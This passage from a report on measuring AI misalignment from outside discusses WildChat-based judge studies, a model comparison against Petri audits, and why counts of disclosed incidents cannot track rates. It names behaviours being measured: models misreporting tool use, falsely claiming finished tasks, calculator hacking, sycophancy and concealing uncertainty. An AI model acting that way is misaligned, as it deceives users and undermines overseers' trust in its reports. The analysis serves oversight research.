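WildChat was least accurate for six agent-related behaviours, such as misreporting tool use or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight are the agent-related ones. The two figures must come from different calculations, so it is uncertain how much larger the agent-related errors are.

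The gap is easy to explain. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024, about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% of the sample consisted only of a greeting. Conversations like these rarely require a model to use tools or work through a long task. Encouragingly, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was an exception, occurring at similar rates on WildChat and in real use.

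Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which can show whether it knew a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for replies that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

#### Comparing companies

WildChat conversations can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with artificial conversations. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

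Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as accuracy and following instructions. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but the replacement could have the same bias. The comparison also gives little information about rare harms. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless replies are consistent with a rate as high as 30 per 100,000, six times the baseline in the running example.

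One advantage of a fixed public collection over a company's logs is that its requests never change, so a rise on repeated tests can't come from a shift in the traffic mix. An outside group could run the same conversations on every new release and chart the results, as long as it also kept the judge fixed.

The fixed collection can't show harm from new uses, though. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. WildChat stopped collecting conversations at about the time this change began.

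### Counting incidents without a denominator

Outsiders can also learn about misbehaviour from the incidents that developers disclose. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months and a process for disclosing more. Such reports explain how particular failures happened, but counting them can't show whether failures are becoming more likely.

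The expected number of published reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = uses of the system × misbehaviour rate × share noticed × share published

People want to know the rate of misbehaviour, but the number of reports also depends on how much the models are used, what share of failures staff notice, and what share of those the company publishes. Suppose that over the next six months, use of OpenAI's models doubles and better monitoring raises the share of failures that staff notice by half. The number of reports would triple even if the rate had not changed. If instead the rate doubled but the company published half as large a share of what it found, the number of reports would stay the same.

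Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is introducing a new way for staff to report safety problems internally. If it works, staff will report failures that they would previously have ignored, so the number of reported incidents could rise even as the company becomes more careful.

Six reports is also a small number. If the next six months brought 12, the conditional test would give a p-value of about 12%, so the doubling could easily be chance. The count would have to reach 15 for the p-value to fall below 5%, and even that would show only that the number of reports had risen.

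Such counts could be used to track a rate only if the developer published how many tasks or conversations its monitors checked and when the monitors or reporting rules changed. Separating incidents found by routine checks from those somebody happened to notice would also help. If the number of checks were known and the detection method stayed stable, the developer could chart the routine incidents like any other harm.
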